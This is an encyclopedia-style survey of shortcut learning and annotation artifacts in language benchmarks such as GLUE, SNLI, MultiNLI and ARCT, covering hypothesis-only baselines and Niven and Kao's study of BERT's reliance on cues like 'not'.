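# Shortcut learning and dataset artifacts as grounds for doubting progress on language benchmarks, 2019–2022

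## Language benchmarks, fine-tuned models and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a decision rule that works on a benchmark's own data but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work. In research on language models, the term was part of a dispute that ran roughly from 2018 to 2022. Models were reaching human-level scores on well-known tests of language understanding, and several research groups found that accidental regularities in the test data accounted for part of those scores. Sceptics took this as a reason to doubt that ever larger models represented real progress, while others thought it discredited only the tests.

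### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and an agreed scoring method, so that research groups can compare their systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of the scores. The best-known language benchmark of the period was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled from nine existing English datasets (*GLUE*, 2018). Its tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. Researchers may build their system however they like. They run it on the test items and upload its answers to the GLUE website, which scores each task and averages the nine scores with equal weight. The test labels for four of the datasets were private, so nobody could train on them.

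A score means little unless we know what guessing would score. Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three. If one label is more common than the rest, a program that always gives that label beats random guessing without any skill. In GLUE's smallest task, a set of puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, about 65% of test items share one label. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that as late as May 2019, no system on the leaderboard had done better on this task than a program that always gives the more common label.

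### Natural language inference

Four of the nine GLUE tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI), and much of the dispute concerned this task. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is labelled neutral.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from the premise, because one woman and two men make three. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" could well be true, but the premise does not establish it, so the label is neutral. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts the premise.

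The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,000 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues published in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed paid online workers an image caption and had them write one hypothesis for each label. A successor, MultiNLI, used much the same procedure but took its premises from many kinds of writing and speech. It is the largest NLI task in GLUE, with 393,000 training examples.

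Bowman and colleagues chose the task because they regarded entailment and contradiction as fundamental to understanding language. People who share that view are likely to read a high NLI score as a sign of understanding, but the later findings put that inference in doubt.

### BERT and fine-tuning

The early findings centred on BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). Like other neural networks, it consists of a fixed arrangement of calculations and many adjustable weights, or parameters. The larger version has 340 million of them. The team trained BERT in two stages.

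The first stage, pretraining, used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with no human labels. The model was trained on two tasks. In one, the training program picked 15% of the word pieces in a passage, blanked out most of them, and trained the model to predict the original pieces from the words on both sides. In the other, the model received two stretches of text and predicted whether the second had followed the first in the source, which was true half the time.

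The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the pretrained weights further on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, the researchers join premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a separator between them and a special marker in front. BERT computes a list of 1,024 numbers, *C*, at the position of the marker. A small new layer, with about three thousand weights *W*, multiplies *C* into three scores, one per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training then adjusts *W* and all of the pretrained weights to raise the probability of the correct label, so each task ends up with its own altered copy of the model. Devlin and colleagues made three passes through the training examples for each GLUE task, and they report that anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce any of their results within an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

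BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for OpenAI's earlier GPT. On MultiNLI it reached 86.7% accuracy, 4.6 points above the previous best.

Nangia and Bowman repeated the fine-tuning with no more than 500 examples per task. Accuracy on MultiNLI dropped to 61.8%, still far above chance, and the GLUE average dropped to 68.5. Much of BERT's performance therefore depended on the large labelled training sets, not on pretraining alone. BERT may have needed many examples to learn what entailment is or to pick up the peculiarities of MultiNLI, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

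### Passing the human baselines

GLUE's human baseline came from the same study. Nangia and Bowman gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. The average score was 87.1. When they wrote, on May 24, 2019, the best model scored 83.9. Microsoft announced that its MT-DNN system scored 87.6 on June 6, and by early July the top score was 88.4.

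The human baseline measures non-experts with very little practice, so Nangia and Bowman called it conservative. On the Quora questions, the workers agreed with the official labels 80.4% of the time and BERT agreed 89.3% of the time. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs and the workers on 20, and Nangia and Bowman admit that they could not write concise instructions that matched the labels. On such a task, a model can beat the human score partly by learning patterns specific to one dataset's labels.

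GLUE's designers introduced a replacement in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and chose six more from about 30 proposals, discarding candidates that were too easy for a BERT-based system. Estimated human performance on the eight tasks was 89.8. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related datasets, and the designers expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close.

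Models passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE in under two years. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, dates a score of 90.2 by Google's T5 + Meena to January 5, 2021, and a score of 90.3 by Microsoft's DeBERTa to the following day. The order is not quite certain, because the publication record of *DeBERTa* (2020) dates that model's first passing the human estimate to December. The researchers got the 90.3 by combining the outputs of several models, known as an ensemble. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *DeBERTa* that a single model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9, a tenth of a point above the human estimate. By then the field used the two benchmarks as "a general marker of progress", according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which criticizes that role.

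### How a model succeeds by a rule nobody intended

Benchmark designers usually collect one pool of examples and split it at random into a training set and a test set. The split guards against memorisation because the test items are new to the model. It does not guard against a regularity that runs through the whole pool, because that regularity appears in both sets.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for position. It had learned where the stars and moons were, but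 nothing useful about their shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position or size, and a test set from the same source could not have revealed which rule the network had learned.

An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on those new examples, and so earns a high place on a leaderboard, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule succeeds on both. They concede that which rule counts as intended depends on human expectation, though people usually have firm ideas about it. Finding a shortcut therefore requires test data from another source, chosen so that the suspected rule and the intended rule give different answers.

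An annotation artifact is a pattern left in a dataset by the way people wrote or labelled it, which lets a model predict the label without the intended reasoning. For instance, Gururangan and colleagues found that workers asked to write a contradiction often just negated something, as in the sentence about not taking money for the sticks.

A superficial cue is a surface feature of an input that correlates with the right answer in one dataset, so a model can use it to choose answers. Geirhos and colleagues cite a collection of short arguments in which the presence of the word "not" let BERT pick the correct line of argument more often than chance. An artifact, by contrast, is a fact about how a dataset came to be as it is.

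A heuristic is a general rule that a model follows and that often gives the right answer but is invalid. In NLI, for example, a model might answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This rule is invalid because "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer", although both sentences contain the same words. In SNLI, however, Gururangan and colleagues found such complete overlap in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and only 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, the rule would be right for roughly 95% of the pairs it applies to, so training on SNLI would rarely penalize a model for following it.

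In shortcut learning, a model comes to depend on rules of this kind. It also happens outside language. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to predict pneumonia.

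They hold that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset merely grows, a point against those in the later dispute who expected scale to solve the problem. They object to inferring a high-level ability from a dataset score, and advise researchers not to credit a model with one when shortcut learning would explain the result. But they add that none of this implies that neural networks cannot acquire such abilities.

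### Few-shot prompting and the scaling hypothesis

Few-shot prompting became prominent in 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In few-shot prompting, the weights stay fixed and the user puts a few solved examples into the model's input, usually 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. Brown and colleagues argued that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of its training data, which makes it a risk when a large model is fine-tuned on one narrow dataset. They cited the work on NLI artifacts and accepted that human-level scores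 of fine-tuned models may exaggerate real ability. A few dozen examples in a prompt give a model much less opportunity to learn the quirks of a dataset, though GPT-3's few-shot scores often trailed those of fine-tuned models.

GPT-3 was also built on the expectation that a larger model would perform better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had measured how a model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text badly, depends on the scale of training. They found that, with enough data and compute, the loss follows a power law: it is proportional to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters and α is a small positive constant. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and of compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while architectural details such as the network's width or depth made little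 difference within a wide range. The returns diminish, as each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the loss by only a few percent, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

The scaling hypothesis goes further than these measurements. It is the view that larger models trained on more data with more compute keep gaining general abilities without fundamentally new methods. Kaplan and colleagues had established a trend in text prediction, but better prediction does not obviously mean better reasoning or understanding. Brown and colleagues wrote that loss correlates well with performance on many language tasks, so the ability to learn from examples in a prompt would plausibly also grow strongly with scale.

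This argument depends on benchmark scores. Falling loss and rising scores together were good evidence for the hypothesis if models earned those scores by understanding sentences, but much weaker evidence if they relied on cues like the word "not" and overlapping words, however smooth the curves were. Scores driven by such cues could mean that the gains of larger models were illusory, or only that the tests were too weak to distinguish real gains from false ones.

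## Crowd-written test sentences that gave away the answer, 2018

In 2018, several research groups found that a program could label a large share of NLI test items correctly without reading the premise. This was possible because paid workers had written the hypotheses in the two largest NLI datasets, one for each label, and the wording differed from label to label.

### One sentence for each label

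About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the hypotheses for SNLI. Bowman and colleagues asked them for three captions for a photo they could not see, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. They illustrated this with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", for which the true example was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

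This method yields equal numbers of each label, and every hypothesis comes with a label. To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues showed about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each, and for 98% of these pairs at least three of the five labels agreed. This check could not have found the problem, because every pair can have the right label while the wording of the hypotheses still differs between labels across the dataset.

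Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, set out to make MultiNLI harder and more varied than SNLI. They took premises from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government reports, telephone calls and travel guides, and kept five of the ten out of the training set. The test set therefore has a matched part, from the same kinds of text as the training data, and a mismatched part, from the other five. But the variety was in the premises, and the 387 workers had much the same job as SNLI's workers.

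Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers fell into habits that let them write quickly. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the premise vaguer. In an example from the researchers' conference poster, "Some men and boys are playing frisbee in a grassy area" became "People play frisbee outdoors". Words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are therefore typical of entailment in SNLI. To write a neutral sentence, workers added a detail that the premise left open, often an adjective, a purpose or a reason. For a premise about a group of excited athletes in a huddle, one worker wrote that they were huddled together "because they are working together".

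Contradictions often contain a negation. One worker responded to a caption about a man in a red cap with "Nobody wears a cap." Workers also often picked something that could not be happening at the same time. Most photos show people doing something, so "sleeping" contradicts nearly all of them. Cats are common in contradictions too, probably because the photos contain so many dogs.

The instructions may have caused some of this. In the example about the two dogs, the true caption contains "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

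Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer than entailed ones. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI.

### Ranking the give-away words

To find the words most typical of each label, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every word and label in the training set:

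PMI(*word*, *label*) = log [ *p*(*word*, *label*) / ( *p*(*word*) × *p*(*label*) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together. The denominator is how often they would occur together if they were independent, in which case the PMI is zero. Dividing both by *p*(*word*) gives an equivalent form that is easier to use, the logarithm of the ratio of the label's share among hypotheses with the word to its share among all hypotheses.

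*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports word counts for a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions. Contradictions make up about a third of all pairs, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "nobody" and the contradiction label, using natural logarithms, is log(0.93 / 0.333) = log 2.79 ≈ 1.03. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, which gives log 2.52 ≈ 0.92.

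The highest possible PMI is log 3 ≈ 1.10. A word that occurred only five times, always in contradictions, would reach that value but help with almost no test items. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts, which pulls the PMI of rare words towards zero. If we add 100 to each word's count under each label, "Nobody" has a contradiction share of (551 + 100) / (592 + 300) = 0.73 and a PMI of 0.78. "Sleeping" ranks above it at 0.83, and the word with five occurrences drops to 0.03.

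Even the top-ranked words are not very frequent. "Sleeping" appears in only about 3% of the contradictions in this sample. Gururangan and colleagues infer that workers had many habits, so a program needs to combine many weak cues to guess labels well.

### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline measures how much of an NLI test a classifier can solve without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained one on the hypotheses and their labels using fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items, 53.9% of MultiNLI's matched items and 52.3% of its mismatched items. Always giving the most common label scores between 34% and 36% on these tests.

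Gururangan and colleagues describe this as two thirds of SNLI being solvable from artifacts, which slightly overstates the effect because random guessing already gets a third right. A program that knew half of the SNLI answers and guessed the rest would also score 67%. For MultiNLI, the share it would need to know is about 30%, which is still a lot for a program that never sees the premise.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers had written on request: 69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI, and about 55% against 35% on MultiNLI. For the other eight, researchers had paired or generated the sentences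 in some other way, and on four of those the network did no better than guessing the most common label.

Cues also appeared in a dataset where a program had made the hypotheses by swapping single words. The hypotheses that were not entailed were often ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues looked at 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second.

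Another dataset, SPR, has hypotheses about the participants in an event, such as whether they were sentient. The network scored 86.6% there, above the best published result of 80.6% for systems that had both sentences. It correctly labelled "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false, as anybody who knows what experts and campaigns are could do. Poliak and colleagues regard this as background knowledge and not strictly wrong for language understanding, though such items do not test inference from a premise. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come from background knowledge rather than dataset artifacts, and we need to look at the items to tell which. Background knowledge explains rather little of the result on SNLI, whose hypotheses mention sleeping people and cats.

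Poliak and colleagues asked that future dataset papers report this baseline. The cues remain in SNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, scores 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. It argues that NLI models should be judged against the hypothesis-only score instead of chance level. This is sensible advice, but the 28-point difference may understate how much real inference the model does, because a model given both sentences may solve an item by reading them even where a cue would also have worked.

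### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues next tested how much the best NLI models of the time relied on these cues. They split each test set into "easy" items, which the fastText classifier had classified correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. They then trained three neural networks on the ordinary training sets, using both sentences of each pair, and scored them on each part. The networks were the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), none of which was pretrained the way BERT was.

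| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The scores on the mismatched part were similar, with 56.2%, 58.9% and 64.4% on the hard items.

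Gururangan and colleagues conclude that researchers had overestimated the success of NLI models and that the task remained a hard open problem. This is well supported as a claim about how capable the models were. DIIN scored 86.5% on SNLI, which looks close to solved, but only 72.7% on the items where the cues do not help.

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" is less convincing when it attributes most of the models' success to the easy items, because those items are also most of the SNLI test set. The published scores imply that about 72% of DIIN's correct answers on SNLI came from easy items, which make up 67% of the test set. On matched MultiNLI, the figures are about 61% and 54%.

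The hard items are the ones fastText got wrong, so they are not a neutral sample. A model that made the same decisions as fastText would score zero on them, and a model that guessed would score about 33%. The three networks scored between 56% and 73%, which they could hardly have done without using the premise. Some items may also be hard for reasons unrelated to cues, since fastText was more likely to misclassify ambiguous or mislabelled pairs. Gururangan and colleagues give no human score on the hard items for comparison. The drop in scores from easy to hard items probably exaggerates how much the models depended on artifacts.

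How the models compare with each other matters more for a dispute about progress. They rank the same on the hard items as on the full tests. From DAM to DIIN, accuracy on SNLI rose by 3.3 points on the hard items and 1.0 on the easy ones, and on matched MultiNLI by 8.3 and 2.3. The easy scores had less room to rise, which accounts for part of the difference. But if the newer models had only become better at using give-away words, the hard scores should have stayed flat or fallen. So the artifacts inflated the scores, but at least part of the improvement from one model to the next was real. The models differ in design, so the comparison does not show what scaling up a single model would do.

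Other models showed the same weakness. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that InferSent, the network Poliak and colleagues had adapted, reached above 95% accuracy on easy items but below 60% on hard ones. It also found that pretrained models, including BERT, were vulnerable to the hard items.

Deleting the easy items would not have repaired the datasets. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a new cue. Deletion would also discard some real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". The researchers suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead, and giving workers better prompts or training.

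### What the score leaves open

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses in a dataset carry information about the labels. It does not show that a model given both sentences uses that information, because that model can also learn from how the sentences relate. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) still draws this distinction. The score also does not identify the cues, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data, points out.

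Changing the premise while leaving the hypothesis alone can show whether a full model uses both. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took items that a premise-blind classifier had labelled correctly and edited the premises so that the right label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep its old answer. The study found that models trained on both sentences learned to use the premise, even against a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reported more mixed results from counterfactual tests. Depending on the task and data, models trained on full inputs may still rely on cues from one part. Researchers therefore need a separate experiment to show whether a given model follows the cues, because the 2018 classifiers could not show this.

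A low score from a classifier that sees only the hypothesis also doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some simple patterns are visible only when both sentences are present. In one example, hypotheses about a crying child are associated with contradiction when the premise contains the word "camera", presumably because children smile for photos. Neither word is enough by itself, so the classifier could miss the pattern. It also misses any word overlap between the two sentences, which later proved important for BERT.

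### The same defect in recent datasets

Language models have since taken over some of the writing from crowd workers, and the correct label is easier to guess from the models' sentences. Proebsting and Poliak had three models write hypotheses using the original SNLI instructions and a third of its training premises. A BERT classifier that received only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on human-written SNLI. A much simpler classifier that received only the ten most informative words still scored above 60% on each machine-written dataset, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

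The three models were GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and their sentences show cruder versions of the patterns found in the workers' sentences. "Swimming" appears in roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times. The labels were mostly accurate. In a manual check of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. However, they studied unfiltered output, and most datasets of this kind go through some filtering before release.

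Truthfulness tests have a similar problem. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and its current version offers one true and one false answer to each. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reduced every answer to six numbers measuring negation, hedging, length and variety of words. A simple classifier given these numbers but not the question separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation was the strongest cue. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this cue is partly legitimate, because the truthful response to a misconception is often a denial.

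HaluEval QA tests whether models can recognise made-up answers. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its accurate ones. Namjoo and colleagues measured such cues by AUC, the probability that a classifier using them ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. The AUC was 0.973 for HaluEval QA and 0.715 for TruthfulQA, where chance is 0.5. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same defect. Namjoo and colleagues also removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the cues, which left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528.

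In fact verification, a system has to decide whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied where the passages for the third label come from. They trained DeBERTa on scientific claims with a fixed placeholder standing in for insufficient evidence. It recognised new placeholders perfectly, but it recognised none of 54 real, related passages that human annotators said did not settle the claim. Training on passages that shared many words with the claim raised recognition of the real passages to 69%.

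Qiu and colleagues chose the placeholder as an extreme case, so the result demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate how common it is. They also tried Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model. It handled the difficult passages well with no further training, but after fine-tuning on placeholders it failed in the same way as DeBERTa. The narrow training data created the shortcut in a model that had managed without it, the risk Brown and colleagues had associated with fine-tuning in 2020.

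The worst case is probably ISOT, a popular corpus of real and fake news. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that the articles' topic labels separate the two classes perfectly, so a program can classify the articles without using their text. The name of the news agency Reuters also appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. Removing both cues and thousands of duplicate articles hardly lowered the scores, because the real articles all came from one agency and still shared its style. Models trained on ISOT did little better than chance at ranking claims from LIAR, an independent test.

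Verma also compared a simple linear classifier with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT scored higher on the corpus itself, but when the topics changed, its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the linear classifier. Verma concludes that added capacity exploits the shortcut more efficiently. This is a small-scale example of the sceptics' argument, but one small pretrained model and one linear classifier are weak evidence for a claim about capacity in general.

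Some new NLI datasets pass the hypothesis-only test. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that the scores of two fine-tuned models dropped sharply without the premise. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21% to 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and 77% to 88% with both sentences. The two models in the SEA-NLI check are general-purpose models with 27 billion parameters. Unless such a model is first trained on labelled hypotheses from the dataset, it can't learn their peculiarities, so its failure to guess the labels is weaker evidence than a trained classifier's failure would be.

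## BERT on the argument reasoning test, 2019

The 2018 classifiers had shown that the two largest NLI datasets contained cues, but not whether a pretrained model such as BERT depended on them. Niven and Kao (2019) studied this question in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, using a different test, on which BERT had scored within three points of the human average. They concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's performance on the test.

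### Choosing the missing step of an argument

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) presented the test, known as ARCT. People who give a reason for a claim seldom state the warrant, which is the link that explains why the reason supports the claim. Each item consists of a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, and the system has to pick the one that makes the reason support the claim. In an example from Niven and Kao, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that nobody has to use it. The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the alternative is that all of them redirect to Google.

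If every other search engine led back to Google, people would have no real choice, and the same reason would support the opposite claim. To solve the item, a system needs to know at least that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice relates to monopoly.

Habernal and colleagues took the arguments from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. Crowd workers first wrote the alternative warrant, which linked the reason to the opposite claim. After other steps to weed out nonsense, workers changed the alternative as little as possible to make it support the original claim. Adding or removing a negation is often the smallest change that reverses a sentence, so this procedure probably helped make "not" a cue.

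The designers themselves had suspected that rewriting made the sentences read less smoothly, so they tested a rule that chose whichever warrant was rated less probable by a simple language model. The rule was right for 61.7% of the development items but only 50.0% of the test items, which came from a different year's debates. They had split the 1,970 items by year, with 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing.

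The human performance figures come from 173 people who each answered ten questions drawn from 100 test items. They averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. Niven and Kao call 79.8% the untrained human baseline, but that average includes the trained participants.

### BERT's best run and its typical run

The best of Habernal and colleagues' own systems scored 56.0%. In a public competition in 2018, only one system exceeded 60%. The winner, GIST, which its developers had first trained on NLI data, averaged 71.1%.

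Niven and Kao fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on the 1,210 training items. For each item, they joined the claim and the reason and paired them with each warrant in turn. BERT scored each pair, and the warrant with the higher score was its answer. Its best run reached 77.0% accuracy, which surprised Niven and Kao because nobody had supplied the world knowledge the items seem to require.

The 20 runs differed only in their random seed. In five of them, BERT failed to train and stayed close to chance, a known problem with small datasets. The median was 71.2%, and the 15 successful runs averaged 71.6%. The three-point gap to humans is therefore between BERT's best run and the average person. A typical successful run scored about eight points below the human average, which is still remarkable for a model with so little training on the task.

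### How much the word "not" gives away

Niven and Kao looked at the items BERT found easy and saw that it used words in the warrants, especially "not". They defined three quantities to measure how useful such a cue is. For a word *k* in a dataset of *n* items:

- Applicability, α<sub>k</sub>, is the number of items in which *k* occurs in exactly one of the two warrants.
- Productivity, π<sub>k</sub>, is the share of those α<sub>k</sub> items in which the warrant containing *k* is the correct one.
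- Coverage, ξ<sub>k</sub> = α<sub>k</sub> / *n*, is the share of all items to which the cue applies.

A cue is useful if its productivity is above chance level, here 0.5, and it can raise the total score only as far as its coverage allows. Suppose a program always picks the warrant with the cue and guesses wherever the cue does not apply. Its expected accuracy is

ξ<sub>k</sub>π<sub>k</sub> + (1 − ξ<sub>k</sub>)/2 = 1/2 + ξ<sub>k</sub>(π<sub>k</sub> − 1/2)

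The strongest single-word cue Niven and Kao found was "not". Over the whole dataset, the cue applies to 64% of items (its coverage) and points to the correct answer in 61% of those (its productivity). A program that followed the cue where it applied and guessed elsewhere would score 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.11, or about 57%. In the training set, coverage is 66% and productivity is 65%, which would give the program almost 60%, so fine-tuning rewards a model for following the cue.

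In the test set, however, coverage is 0.77 and productivity is only 0.52, so the program would score less than 52%. Picking "not" therefore explains little of how BERT reached 77%. If cues explain the score, other cues must account for the rest. Niven and Kao name some candidates, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", but they do not calculate what a program could score by combining them. They also found that, among the items that were easy for each model, BERT relied on "not" less often than two simpler models did. They infer that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and use subtler combinations of words.

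### Do the partial inputs account for the whole score?

Niven and Kao measured the combined effect of the cues by training and testing BERT with part of each item missing. This extends the hypothesis-only baseline to an input with three parts. Without the claim or the reason, the argument is incomplete, so a model should not be able to tell which warrant fits.

| What BERT received | Mean | Median | Best run |
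|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Warrants only | 65.6 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2 | 50.3 | 73.2 |

Given only the warrants, BERT's best run was correct 71.2% of the time, about six points below the 77% it reached with the full input. Adding the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains together and conclude that cues account for "the entirety of BERT's performance".

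The sum matches the actual score only for the best runs. The same arithmetic on the medians gives 67.5 − 10.1 − 17.2, or 40.2%, which is below chance and 31 points below the actual median. The medians are also unreliable, because at least half of the runs with claim and warrants stayed at about 50%, and many of those may have failed to train. But the best of 20 runs depends partly on luck, and with 444 test items each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points. Gains of two and four points are therefore too small to support an exact breakdown of the score.

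The gains also need not add up, because the reason and the claim could provide overlapping cues, which the sum would count twice. As with the hypothesis-only baselines, a high score on partial inputs does not rule out that the full model gets its last six points from relating the parts to each other.

The warrants-only score is the strongest part of this evidence. A model given only the warrants scores close to one given the whole argument, both at the median (67.5% against 71.2%) and in the best run. Some of this accuracy may come from background knowledge rather than superficial cues. In the Google example, the correct warrant is true and the alternative is false, so a model could choose correctly by using information about how search engines work, much as Poliak and colleagues' network used the fact that campaigns are not sentient. A model that chose this way would still not be comprehending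 an argument.

### Negating the claim

Niven and Kao's second experiment is more convincing. In ARCT, the alternative warrant makes the reason support the opposite claim, so they could copy each item, negate the claim and swap the correct answer. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the correct warrant is "All other search engines redirect to Google". Most of the negated claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the others.

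They called the originals and copies together an adversarial dataset. Every warrant in it is right once and wrong once, so the words of the warrants no longer carry information about the answer. A model that ignores the claim chooses the same warrant in the original and its copy, gets exactly one right, and so scores 50%.

BERT's best run on the adversarial test set scored 53.3%, with a median of 50.5%. If *b* is the share of pairs in which a model gets both copies right and *w* the share in which it gets both wrong, its accuracy is 1/2 + (*b* − *w*)/2. So *b* exceeded *w* by only about seven percentage points in the best run and about one point in the median run. The fine-tuned models had learned almost nothing about how the claim affects which warrant is correct.

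Niven and Kao say in their text that they trained these models on the original data and used the adversarial version only for validation and testing. The caption of their results table describes the training set as adversarial too, but their footnotes agree with the text. The models thus learned from items full of cues and were then tested on items where the cues were useless. This shows which rule BERT had learned, but not whether it could learn a better one from balanced training items.

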